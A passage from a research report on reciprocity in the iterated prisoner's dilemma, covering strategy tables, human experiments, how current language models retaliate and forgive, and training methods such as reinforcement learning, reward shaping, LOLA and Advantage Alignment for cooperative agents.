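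Tit-for-two-tats ignores a single defection, which is sensible when that defection could easily be a mistake. Suppose 1% of partners always defect and the rest cooperate but slip 1% of the time. If a new partner defects in the first round, the chance that it is a constant defector is 50%. If it defects again in the second, the chance rises to 99%. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* uses this kind of inference to build an agent, the "Bayesian Reciprocator", that estimates what type of partner it faces. The agent often recognises a selfish partner within a few interactions, but takes longer to tell an altruist from another reciprocator because both start by cooperating.

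However, a partner that knows the rule can exploit tit-for-two-tats by defecting every other round. It never triggers retaliation and averages 4, just as it would against an unconditional cooperator. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* credits tit-for-two-tats with withstanding exploitation as well as noise, but the claim about exploitation holds for constant defection, not for this pattern.

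*The Condition for Generous Trust* describes Forgiver as a strategy that retaliates once and then cooperates again, whatever its partner did in the meantime. In *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, where players move in turn, Forgiver did better under noise than tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. If A defects by mistake in that setting, B retaliates and A retaliates in turn, but B is already committed to cooperating on its next move, so the exchange stops. When both players move at once, A's retaliation comes one round later, after B has gone back to cooperating, so B retaliates again and two Forgivers keep taking turns retaliating until the next mistake. The better rule may therefore differ between agents that exchange messages and agents that submit sealed orders.

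The next table compares the rules when players move at the same time. The second column gives the long-run cooperation rate when both players use the same rule with a 1% error rate. The remaining columns give average payoffs per round when there are no errors.

| Rule | Pair's cooperation rate | Rule earns against always-defect | Always-defect earns | Defecting every other round earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
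| Always-cooperate | 99% | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 99% | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 98% | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (1/3) | 97% | 0.67 | 2.33 | 3 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 97% | 0.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (1/10) | 92% | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.65 |
| Forgiver | 75% | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Grim trigger | 1% | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

A partner that always cooperates earns 3, so a figure above 3 in either of the last two columns means the partner does better by defecting. Contrite tit-for-tat looks best overall, but its 98% depends on both players having an accurate record of each other's moves.

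### Extortionate, generous and partner strategies

The rules so far differ in how they treat a lapse, but a reciprocal agent could also use its responses to claim a larger share of the gains. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can fix a linear relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. Their extortionate strategies keep the player's gain at a fixed multiple of its partner's, with both gains measured from the mutual-defection payoff of 1.

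An extortioner can claim three times its partner's gain over the mutual-defection payoff of 1 by cooperating with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being exploited, 7/26 after exploiting its partner and 0 after mutual defection. Against an unconditional cooperator, it defects in an average of 4 rounds out of 11. The extortioner averages 3.73 and the cooperator 1.91, which are gains of 2.73 and 0.91. If the partner defected more, it would lower its own score as well as the extortioner's. In Press and Dyson's simulations, partners that made small changes to raise their own scores always ended up cooperating fully. Learning agents can also go through a stage of extortion during training.

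A partner that understands the arrangement can refuse and accept a loss, hoping the extortioner will settle for less. Tit-for-tat refuses automatically. In the long run it earns the same as its opponent, and an extortioner's strategy allows equal scores only when both players earn 1. But refusing is hard to keep up against an opponent whose strategy is fixed. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs, and extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they faced a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation.

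Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied generous strategies, which fix the ratio between the amounts by which the two players' scores fall short of the mutual-cooperation payoff of 3. The generous player takes the larger shortfall. One such strategy always cooperates after its partner cooperates, cooperates with probability 1/8 after being exploited, and cooperates with probability 1/4 after mutual defection. Its partner's shortfall is always half its own. Against a constant defector, it earns 0.78 and the defector earns 1.89, so their shortfalls are 2.22 and 1.11.

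Stewart and Plotkin found that extortion does well only in very small populations, and that populations spend far more time near certain generous strategies than expected by chance. In a population of 100, however, strategies that earn higher payoffs can replace a generous one unless the partner's shortfall is at least about 51% of the generous player's. A cooperator that absorbs nearly all the loss from a defection can therefore be replaced.

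Hilbe and colleagues call generous strategies of this kind partners. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (2020) specifies that if a defection leaves a partner with less than R, the defector must also get less than R. The defector may still get more than the partner. In *Study examines how 'partner and rival' strategies can foster or destroy cooperation* (2018), Nowak explains that somebody using a partner strategy has to accept this, but "if they exploit me, they get a lower payoff than if they fully cooperated."

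A rival strategy never earns less than its opponent. Extortioners and constant defectors are rivals. Tit-for-tat is both a partner and a rival if neither player makes a mistake and the game is long enough that the first round doesn't matter.

Pal and colleagues use a slightly weaker definition of a partner, in which the strategy must cooperate fully with its own copy and no opponent may earn more against it than the copy does. Generous tit-for-tat meets this definition but fails the stricter one if it forgives exactly one third of defections. An opponent that defects every other round then averages 3, while the generous player gets 2.17. A developer who wants defection to lower an opponent's payoff has to keep the forgiveness rate below the limit in Nowak and Sigmund's formula.

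### What people do when moves can go wrong

How well a rule does also depends on the rules that others use. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money at Harvard. After each round the game continued with probability 7/8. In the main sessions the computer reversed each move with probability 1/8. Players learned when it had reversed their own move, but they couldn't tell whether a partner's defection was deliberate. A player who cooperated lost 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session.

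When the partner received only 3 points, always-defect was the only equilibrium and people cooperated in 32% of rounds, compared with 49% to 61% with the larger benefits. Fudenberg and colleagues also measured leniency (how often a player kept cooperating after the partner's first defection) and forgiveness (how often a player who had begun to retaliate cooperated again in the next round). They varied the error rate in the sessions with the 8-point benefit.

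| Error rate | Overall cooperation | Leniency | Forgiveness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

People were more patient when a defection might have been an accident, and many later gave this as their reason. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which of 20 strategies best fitted the choices. At the highest error rate and the 8-point benefit, lenient strategies made up about 63% of play and tit-for-tat only 7%. The most common lenient strategy, tit-for-two-tats, made up 20%. They found nobody using win-stay lose-shift, although it was an equilibrium in those sessions. They had expected people to find it odd to cooperate just after both sides had defected, as that strategy requires.

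More patient reciprocal rules also scored higher. Given the mix of strategies in those sessions, tit-for-two-tats would earn an estimated 29.7 points a game, tit-for-tat 29.0, always-cooperate 28.1, grim trigger 24.0 and always-defect 21.0. Grim trigger, the harshest reciprocal rule, therefore did worse than unconditional cooperation. With the 3-point benefit, always-defect came first at 3.7, while tit-for-tat earned 2.4, tit-for-two-tats earned 1.5 and always-cooperate lost 1.25.

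Leniency succeeded in the first case partly because other players didn't take advantage of it. A version of tit-for-two-tats that opens with a defection would have earned slightly more still, but nobody seems to have used it. Software that searches for the best reply might well find it.

The players' leniency seems to have been strategic. Fudenberg and colleagues also asked them to divide money with a stranger who had no say, and those who gave more were not more lenient in the main game. FORRT's replication atlas entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* lists one successful replication of the experiment, by Camerer and colleagues in 2016.

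### Three settings

Reciprocity covers a family of rules, so a developer who chooses it still has to decide how quickly the agent retaliates, how harshly, and when it stops. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates more slowly than tit-for-tat, and grim trigger never stops retaliating. These choices can be made separately. For example, one strategy that appeared in the Harvard experiment waits for two defections in a row and then punishes twice.

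In Lerer and Peysakhovich's switching rule, a threshold determines when the agent begins punishing its partner and keeps small errors in the agent's estimates from triggering punishment. A multiplier α, greater than 1, determines how far the partner's loss must exceed its gain, and therefore how many rounds the punishment lasts. In the prisoner's dilemma, one defection against a cooperator gains the partner 2, and each round of mutual defection costs it 2 compared with cooperation. If future rounds count as much as the current one and α is 1.5, the loss must exceed 3, so the agent defects for two rounds and then stops. If α is 2.5, the loss must exceed 5, so the agent defects for three.

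## How do current language models respond to defection before any such training?

A language model has some way of responding to defection before anyone trains it to cooperate. It has learned from text that discusses the prisoner's dilemma at length, and its maker has trained it to follow instructions. Researchers have measured how models retaliate and forgive at this stage.

### Two early findings

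The first well-known result came from *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), in which Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds with a partner that defected once and otherwise cooperated. GPT-4 cooperated at first, but never again after the defection, as a grim trigger strategy would. Renaming the options, or paying in dollars or coins instead of points, made no difference. But GPT-4 went back to cooperating when told that the other player could make mistakes.

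A year later, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, reported that GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 were more forgiving than people. The models played 100 rounds against a partner that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. When the partner defected in fewer than 30% of rounds, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 seldom retaliated. The comparison with people relied on earlier experiments, because no people played this game against the random partner.

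The two studies paired their models with different kinds of partners. In Akata and colleagues' study, the partner defected once and otherwise cooperated, so forgiving it would have restored mutual cooperation. In Fontana and colleagues' study, the partner's moves didn't depend on the model's, so neither retaliation nor forgiveness could change them, and the best reply was to defect every time. Akata and colleagues also used the least random setting for the model's output, while Fontana and colleagues allowed more variation and repeated each game 100 times.

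Fontana and colleagues showed their models only the last ten rounds, and with this limit Llama 2 kept defecting against a partner that always defected. When given the whole record instead, it soon began defecting but gradually returned to cooperation, and was cooperating fully after round 50. The researchers suggest that Llama 2 has trouble extracting useful information from long prompts, so some apparent forgiveness may be a failure to keep track of earlier rounds.

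The third model, Llama 3, behaved much more like GPT-4. It cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds if the partner ever defected, and in nearly all of them if the partner never did. Against a partner that cooperates nine times in ten, grim trigger would cooperate in about 10 rounds out of 100, or about 38 if it could see only the last ten. Tit-for-tat would cooperate in about 90. The studies therefore appear to conflict only over GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and even those two resembled grim trigger when the partner defected often. None of the three models was nice, retaliatory and forgiving at once in any condition. Axelrod attributed much of tit-for-tat's success to that combination.

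### Why the cooperation rate is not enough

How often a model cooperates depends on its partners as well as on its own rule. If half of its partners always cooperate, half always defect, and every game lasts ten rounds, tit-for-tat cooperates ten times with each cooperator and once with each defector, or in 55% of rounds overall. Grim trigger has the same rate, and so does an agent that ignores its partner and cooperates at random 55% of the time.

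The cooperation rate is even less informative about how a model responds to defection when every partner cooperates. Pal and colleagues had five models play one another and told them that the game would last at least ten rounds. All five cooperated in every round. Asked what they would do after a defection, the same models gave answers ranging from returning to cooperation at the first opportunity to never cooperating again.

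A better test pairs the model with a scripted partner that cooperates for several rounds, defects once, and then cooperates to the end, as in Akata and colleagues' experiment. The model's next moves show whether it ignores the defection, retaliates once or keeps defecting. If it keeps defecting, a second scripted defection by the partner helps distinguish grim trigger from win-stay lose-shift.

It also helps to test the model with a partner that never defects, to see whether the model sometimes defects unprovoked, and with one that always defects, to see how much payoff the model gives away. It makes sense to vary the round of the planned defection and leave many rounds after it, because a model that is slow to return to cooperation could otherwise look permanently unforgiving.

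### Retaliation and return

Pal and colleagues measured responses to defection without playing out a game. Their prompt labeled the two options L and R, gave the payoffs used throughout this report (5, 3, 1 and 0), and described the outcome of the previous round. They asked each model for its next move 50 times after each of the four outcomes, and for an opening move another 50 times. The table shows the share of cooperative answers. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the average payoff per round for a partner that always defects in a very long game.

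| Model | First round | CC | CD | DC | DD | Constant defector earns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 2.18 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 2.72 |

None of the five models cooperated unconditionally. After being exploited, four defected every time and Llama 3.3 did so in 37 of 50 trials. They differed more in whether and how soon they would cooperate again. If a partner defected once and then cooperated, Claude Sonnet 4 would retaliate for only one round, since its entries exactly match Forgiver's. GPT-4o, whose entries match grim trigger's, would never stop retaliating, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would hardly ever stop. GPT-5 would have roughly an even chance of returning to cooperation in each round. The researchers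 used settings that make the models' output nearly deterministic, so 50 identical answers mainly show that the same prompt gives the same result. They are weak evidence of how the model would answer a reworded prompt.

The low DC entries for GPT-4o and Gemini are also ambiguous. Each prompt described only the previous round, in which the model had defected against a cooperator and earned 5, and mentioned no earlier provocation. A model that defected again could have been continuing a punishment or repeating a move that had worked well.

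Some models responded differently when given two rounds of history instead of one. Claude Sonnet 4 defected after a round of mutual cooperation if its partner had exploited it in the round before that, while the other four models cooperated. Claude would rarely reach that history in play because it would normally have retaliated immediately, but its defection there shows that the four probabilities don't fully describe how it responds to a longer history. Llama 3.3 cooperated so readily in the two-round version that its strategy was no longer an equilibrium.

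In an infinitely long game, all five one-round strategies meet Pal and colleagues' weaker definition of a partner. With a 1% chance of ending after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama 3.3's still do. Claude's narrowly fails. A player who always defects against it earns 5 and 1 in alternate rounds, starting with 5, for an expected total of (5 + δ)/(1 − δ²). At δ = 0.99 that is about 301, compared with 300 for cooperating throughout. GPT-5's strategy fails by the same calculation. Gemini's fails because it sometimes defects in the first round, so it doesn't cooperate fully with its own copy.

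Claude and GPT-5 fail Hilbe and colleagues' stricter definition even in the infinite game, because a player that always defects earns 3 against them, the same as it would by cooperating. So in the component pool, B's firm would lose nothing by padding its order every month. Claude's strategy still finished first against the other models' strategies in 12 of Pal and colleagues' 15 tournaments, but those tournaments included few strategies that would keep exploiting it.

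In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) observed 25 models in play across 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma against 13 fixed strategies. Prompts stated the number of rounds and gave the full history. Affonso then pooled the cooperation games and calculated how often each model cooperated immediately after its partner cooperated and immediately after its partner defected.

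| Model | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall cooperation rate of the 25 models, at 71.5%, and was one of the most clearly conditional cooperators. It cooperated after only 4.5% of defections, although Affonso illustrates its play with an example in which it cooperates with a partner that has just defected twice. A reader who saw only the overall rate could easily conclude that the model lets itself be exploited.

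Affonso calls Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 "strict reciprocators" and the Gemini 3 models "grudge-holders", because the Gemini models almost never cooperated after a defection. That doesn't show a grudge, since tit-for-tat and grim trigger both defect immediately after a defection. GPT-4.1 also cooperated after a defection less often than Gemini 3 Pro, yet Affonso classes it as a strict reciprocator. Distinguishing the two categories requires data on what each model did once a partner had gone back to cooperating, and the first column mixes those rounds with rounds of undisturbed cooperation.

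The final round also distorts that column. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in round 10. Only nine rounds follow a partner's move, so defecting in the last one would limit its rate to 8/9, or about 89%, even with a partner that always cooperated. Part of the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 therefore comes from final-round defection rather than grudges.

### The model's own last move

A model could also keep defecting simply because it tends to repeat itself. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, separated this tendency from reciprocity. They ran 10,000 ten-round games in which two copies of the same model played each other. With the four probabilities written as before, they defined

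reciprocity = (CC + DC)/2 − (CD + DD)/2

persistence = (CC + CD)/2 − (DC + DD)/2.

Reciprocity is how much more likely the model is to cooperate after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected. Persistence is the same comparison for the model's own last move. Tit-for-tat scores 1 on reciprocity and 0 on persistence, and grim trigger scores 0.5 on both.

| Model | Reciprocity | Persistence |
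| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.10 | 0.75 |

Persistence was the larger effect in all five models, though only narrowly for Claude. Qwen was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated than after its partner had defected. If these models do tend to repeat their own moves, one retaliation could lead to continued defection even if the model doesn't track its partner's past defections.

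By contrast, persistence never exceeds reciprocity in Pal and colleagues' table. Persistence minus reciprocity equals CD − DC, which is −1 for Claude Sonnet 4, −0.72 for Llama 3.3 and 0 for GPT-4o. The two studies tested different models in different ways, but Han and colleagues' design may also account for part of the persistence they found. Each of their agents' prompts included either "You are cooperative." or "You are selfish." If one line made a model always cooperate and the other made it always defect, neither agent would be responding to its own last move, but in the pooled data that move would perfectly predict the next one, giving a persistence of 1. Qwen's behaviour differed most between the two lines, and it also had the highest persistence.

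Han and colleagues don't claim to have identified a cause. Separating habit from instruction would require analyzing each persona on its own, or using a scripted partner whose defections don't depend on the model's earlier moves.

### Prompt, game length, payoffs, language and model version

Adding one sentence to the prompt can change which kind of cooperator a model appears to be. When Pal and colleagues added "Be a saint", Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-5 cooperated after every outcome, including exploitation, but Llama 3.3 still retaliated every time. When they added "Maximize your own number of points", Claude always defected, and GPT-4o and Gemini mostly did. Fontana and colleagues similarly instructed their models to get as many points as possible in the long run, which may have made them less forgiving. Singh and colleagues also warn that the instructions heavily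 influence play.

Instructions can have the opposite of their intended effect. In Han and colleagues' games, Qwen and Grok cooperated more when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative.

Information about the game's length had similarly uneven effects. Llama 3.3 forgave 26% of defections when the prompt mentioned only "several rounds", but switched to grim trigger when Pal and colleagues added that the game would end with a 1% probability after each round. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 defected in every round once they told it that the game had some probability of ending after each round. Claude Sonnet 4 did not change its strategy even when the game had a 50% chance of ending after each round, which makes future rounds matter too little for tit-for-tat to deter a single defection.

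Models also differed when they knew which round was the last. In Pal and colleagues' games of exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round and the other four models never defected. In Affonso's games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time up to round 9 and then not at all in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds, while people typically do so in 10% to 20%. Affonso suggests that Claude may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but acknowledges that the model may just not tend to reason backwards from the last round.

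Some responses to payoffs made sense. When Pal and colleagues raised the cost of cooperating from 1 to 9, the number of trials in which GPT-5 cooperated after exploiting its partner fell from 32 of 50 to 11. Llama 3.3 was erratic, cooperating after being exploited in 43 of 50 trials at a cost of 1, 13 at a cost of 2, 30 at a cost of 3 and 5 at a cost of 5.

Cooperation also varied with changes that should have had no effect. Han and colleagues multiplied every payoff by the same number, from 0.01 to 1,000, which left the relative payoffs unchanged. Grok's cooperation rate still varied between 27% and 91%, while Claude Haiku's stayed between 37% and 45%. The size of the effect also depended on the language of the prompt, and the language that produced the most cooperation differed between models. Han and colleagues can't attribute these differences to language alone, because their Arabic and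 Chinese prompts described penalties but told the model to maximise a reward.

Newer versions of a model can cooperate at very different rates from older ones. In Affonso's data, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8%. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, though the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Comparisons between small and large models are less reliable, because the 16 models in the first group, most of them small, played one another as well as fixed strategies, while the nine frontier models played only fixed strategies. A reciprocal model will cooperate less when some of its partners rarely cooperate, as GPT-5 Nano does, so this difference may explain part of the gap between Anthropic's small Haiku models, at about 40%, and its larger ones, at about 70%. The frontier models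 also played only one game per pairing, and the trial counts given for the two groups add up to more than the stated total.

Two studies of Llama 3.3 70B got very different results. Pal and colleagues found that it always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and that it cooperated in every round of their ten-round games, even when it knew the length and had the full history. Affonso found that it cooperated only 14.3% of the time after its partner cooperated, and more often after a defection. The studies used the same payoffs in the basic game, but they differed in the names of the options, the randomness of the output and the partners, and Affonso pooled results from a range of games. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters.

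A statement such as "Llama forgives" or "Claude reciprocates" is therefore incomplete without the model version, the prompt and the set of partners. For a developer about to train a model, the useful baseline is how that exact model responds to planned defections under the training prompt and several others. Without the other prompts, the developer may not be able to tell whether the trained model has learned a new rule or only a response to a particular wording.

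## How is each kind of cooperation trained into a language model?

In reinforcement learning, a model acts many times, and training makes its better-rewarded moves more likely. Developers use it to improve agents at their tasks, but it can also remove the cooperation a model starts with. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to maximize their own rewards in three games. Each model played ten-round matches against a copy of itself, and every model ended up playing greedily in every game.

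One game was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used throughout this report. The researchers labelled the options A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise the game. In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both players know all the values. Each player says how many of each item it wants. If they ask for more of an item than there is, they split it in proportion to their requests, as in the component pool.

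In the third game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each player has a hidden rock-paper-scissors hand, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the better hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message before they request coins. The two average 50 points a round if the player with the better hand gets every coin, but 27.5 if both ask for all ten.

In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models' payoffs started above the payoff for mutual defection and gradually fell towards it. In Split No-Comm, the models learned to ask for as much as possible of every item, including those the other player valued more. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins. The fixed length of ten rounds doesn't seem to be the cause, because Piche and colleagues saw no difference when they trained with matches of random length.

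### Why self-interested training ends in defection

Self-interested training treats the partner as part of the environment, so a model learns to cooperate only if its partner's reactions already make cooperation the higher-scoring choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gains 1 or 2 points in the current round but loses points later if it makes the partner less likely to cooperate. The partner's cooperation is worth 3 points to a player that cooperates and 4 to one that defects. If defecting lowers the probability that the partner cooperates in the next round by r, and points in that round count for 0.9 of points now, the expected loss in that round is at most 0.9 × 4 × r.

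Han and colleagues' reciprocity score, r, measures the same drop. The highest score among their five models was 0.24, which gives a loss of at most 0.86 points, less than the smallest gain from defecting. Piche and colleagues tested different models, but the figure shows that a weak tendency to reciprocate is far from enough to protect cooperation. When both players are cooperating, defecting gains 2 points and loses 2.7r, so r must be above about 0.74 to make defecting a net loss. Tit-for-tat has an r of 1. Once both copies always defect, a model that tries cooperating gets 0 points instead of 1, so training does not lead back to cooperation.

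Training against a tit-for-tat partner doesn't teach a model to cooperate if the reward ignores later rounds. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained the two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 against tit-for-tat. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator earns 4 points instead of the usual 5. They rewarded each answer with the payoff from its own round, and the model learned to defect. An agent that gave the next round more than a third of the weight of the current one would have done better by cooperating.

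### Rewarding the total

Summed-reward training rewards each model with the total payoff of both players, which removes the conflict of interest between them. Lerer and Peysakhovich describe this as equivalent to one "super-agent" controlling both players. The usual convergence guarantees for single-agent learning then apply, whereas two selfish learners may never converge.

The resulting agent has no reason to stop cooperating when its partner exploits it. Within a single round, it even gains more reward by cooperating with a defector, which adds 3 points to the total, than by cooperating with a cooperator, which adds 1.

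Retaliation could still raise the summed reward if it made the partner cooperate later. But in Piche and colleagues' training, the partner also earned the summed reward, so it learned to cooperate without any threat. The models had nobody to deter, and greedy models later exploited them easily. Training on the summed reward against self-interested partners that give in to retaliation might produce a reciprocal agent instead.

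Tennant and colleagues' "Utilitarian" reward is also the sum of both payoffs. After training the model on the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers tested it in five games with new labels for the options, against a partner that moved at random. It almost always cooperated, whatever the partner had just done, even in a game where the players needed to defect to get the highest total. So the model had apparently learned to cooperate rather than to pursue the total. The researchers suggest that training on the prisoner's dilemma biased it towards cooperation, or that it couldn't take the partner's previous move into account.

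### Penalising only betrayal

Tennant and colleagues also tried a reward that depends on the partner's last move. Their "Deontological" reward subtracts 3 points if the model defects against a partner that cooperated in the previous round. Any other valid answer earns 0.

Of the four probabilities, this reward pushes those for CC and DC towards 1 and has no direct effect on those for CD and DD. Always-cooperate, tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and Forgiver avoid the penalty after the first round. Grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift incur it when they keep defecting against a partner that has returned to cooperation. The penalty therefore discourages both grudges and unprovoked defection but still allows the agent to retaliate.

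However, it doesn't reward retaliation. After the partner defects, cooperating and defecting both earn 0, so the model's response depends on its earlier habits and on side effects of training. During training against tit-for-tat, the model came to prefer cooperation in general. When it later faced the random partner, it mostly defected after a defection and rarely after cooperation. The preference during training may partly reflect the partner, since tit-for-tat seldom defects against an agent that cooperates.

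A developer who wants retaliation can add the game payoff to the penalty. With Tennant and colleagues' payoffs, defecting always earns 1 point more than cooperating in the current round. The penalty turns this gain into a loss of 2 if the partner has just cooperated, but leaves it unchanged if the partner has just defected. The combined reward therefore favours the same move as tit-for-tat in every round after the first, even though it includes no payoffs from future rounds. Across five runs, the model trained this way cooperated and defected about equally often, and avoided defecting against a cooperator.

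The penalty needs less information than the summed reward, which requires a developer to know or estimate the partner's payoff. For the penalty, the developer needs only a record of the partner's last move and a rule for which moves count as cooperation. That rule is easy to write for a game with two options but harder for the component pool, where a larger order than usual could be either padding or real demand.

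These rewards can also teach a model more about the labels than about the game. Tennant and colleagues' models carried their behaviour over to new labels, but when the researchers swapped the meanings of the two training labels, the models could not reason with the reversed meanings.

### Copying the choices of a moral preference

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers, without having it play the game. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) computed their example answers from a formula for moral preference. Their game was a one-round prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing, and each player is equally likely to move first.

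The formula gives equal weight to two quantities. One is the payoff the agent expects, given its beliefs about how others will play. The other is the payoff it would get if its partner followed the same strategy, which is meant to capture Kant's idea of acting only on rules that everyone could follow. Lu and colleagues took the beliefs from an experiment with human participants, who on average expected a 33% chance that another player would cooperate when moving first, 28% in response to cooperation, and 11% in response to defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, four strategies score as follows.

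| Strategy | Against the expected partner | If the partner does the same | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 0.92 | 3 | 1.96 |
| Cooperate first, then answer in kind when second | 1.25 | 3 | 2.13 |
| Cooperate when first, defect when second | 1.58 | 2.5 | 2.04 |
| Always defect | 1.88 | 1 | 1.44 |

The strategy that answers in kind scores highest, even when the four strategies left out of the table are included. It scores higher than always cooperating because it retaliates after a defection. If both players followed it, the first player would never defect, so the second would never need to respond to a defection. The choice of response therefore doesn't affect the moral half of the formula, and self-interest favours retaliation.

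Lu and colleagues wrote 400 examples with different payoffs, each containing the calculation and the final choice, and trained GPT-4o on them. When moving second, the trained model cooperated 89% of the time after the first player cooperated and 6% of the time after the first player defected. GPT-4o already reciprocated before this training, with rates of 98% and 2% on the same test. The training made it more sensitive to the payoffs. In one test game, two players following the same strategy do better on average if the second player always defects. In that game, the trained model cooperated only 32% of the time after the first player cooperated.

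A model trained on purely self-interested choices never cooperated when moving second, as intended. But it always cooperated when moving first, even when its stated expectations about the partner made that a poor choice. Lu and colleagues suggest that cooperation was the best opening move in too many of their examples. A developer using this method has to choose examples carefully, since the model can learn a pattern in them instead of the preference behind them. The test also ends after each player moves once, so it can't show whether the model would forgive a partner that returned to cooperation.

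### Shaping how a partner learns

Lerer and Peysakhovich produced reciprocity by programming agents to switch between a selfish and a cooperative policy. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, objected that such hand-written rules limit how widely a method applies, and looked for a learning rule that would produce reciprocity without them. Their method, LOLA, has each agent account for the fact that its partner is also learning.

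Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be agent 1's expected return when θ₁ and θ₂ are the adjustable numbers that determine each agent's behaviour. A self-interested learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁ while treating θ₂ as fixed. LOLA instead raises

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change agent 2 would make in its next learning step. Agent 1 can influence that change. If it responds to cooperation with cooperation and to defection with defection, agent 2's own learning will favour cooperating. LOLA therefore rewards agent 1 for becoming more reciprocal.

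Foerster and colleagues tested this with tiny agents, each described by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each player lost 1 point when both cooperated and 2 when both defected. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round and played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98, with a probability of 20.8%. When a LOLA agent trained alongside an ordinary learner, it outscored that partner, which didn't anticipate it, by −1.28 to −1.54.

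LOLA assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent acts as though it can shape the other without adapting in return. LOLA also needs the partner's parameters, θ₂, or an estimate of them. In a coin-collecting game, agents that had to estimate θ₂ picked up coins of their own colour about 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for agents with access to it. For language models the main obstacle is the amount of computation, which Piche and colleagues say grows with the square of the number of parameters.

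### Advantage Alignment

*LOQA* (2024) reduced the computation needed by modelling how an agent affects the value its partner places on each move, instead of simulating the partner's learning step. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) simplified the calculation further in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* and proved that, under certain conditions, LOLA's update can be rewritten in a form similar to theirs.

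An advantage measures how much better a move turns out for a player than that player could expect on average from that point. Ordinary training makes a move more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's own advantage in round t with

A₁(t) + β × γ × A₂(t) × S(t).

A₁(t) is the agent's own advantage in round t, and A₂(t) is its partner's. S(t) is the sum of the agent's own advantages from earlier rounds, with the previous round's multiplied by γ, the one before that by γ², and so on. Since γ is below 1, recent rounds count more. β controls the strength of the added term, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary self-interested training.

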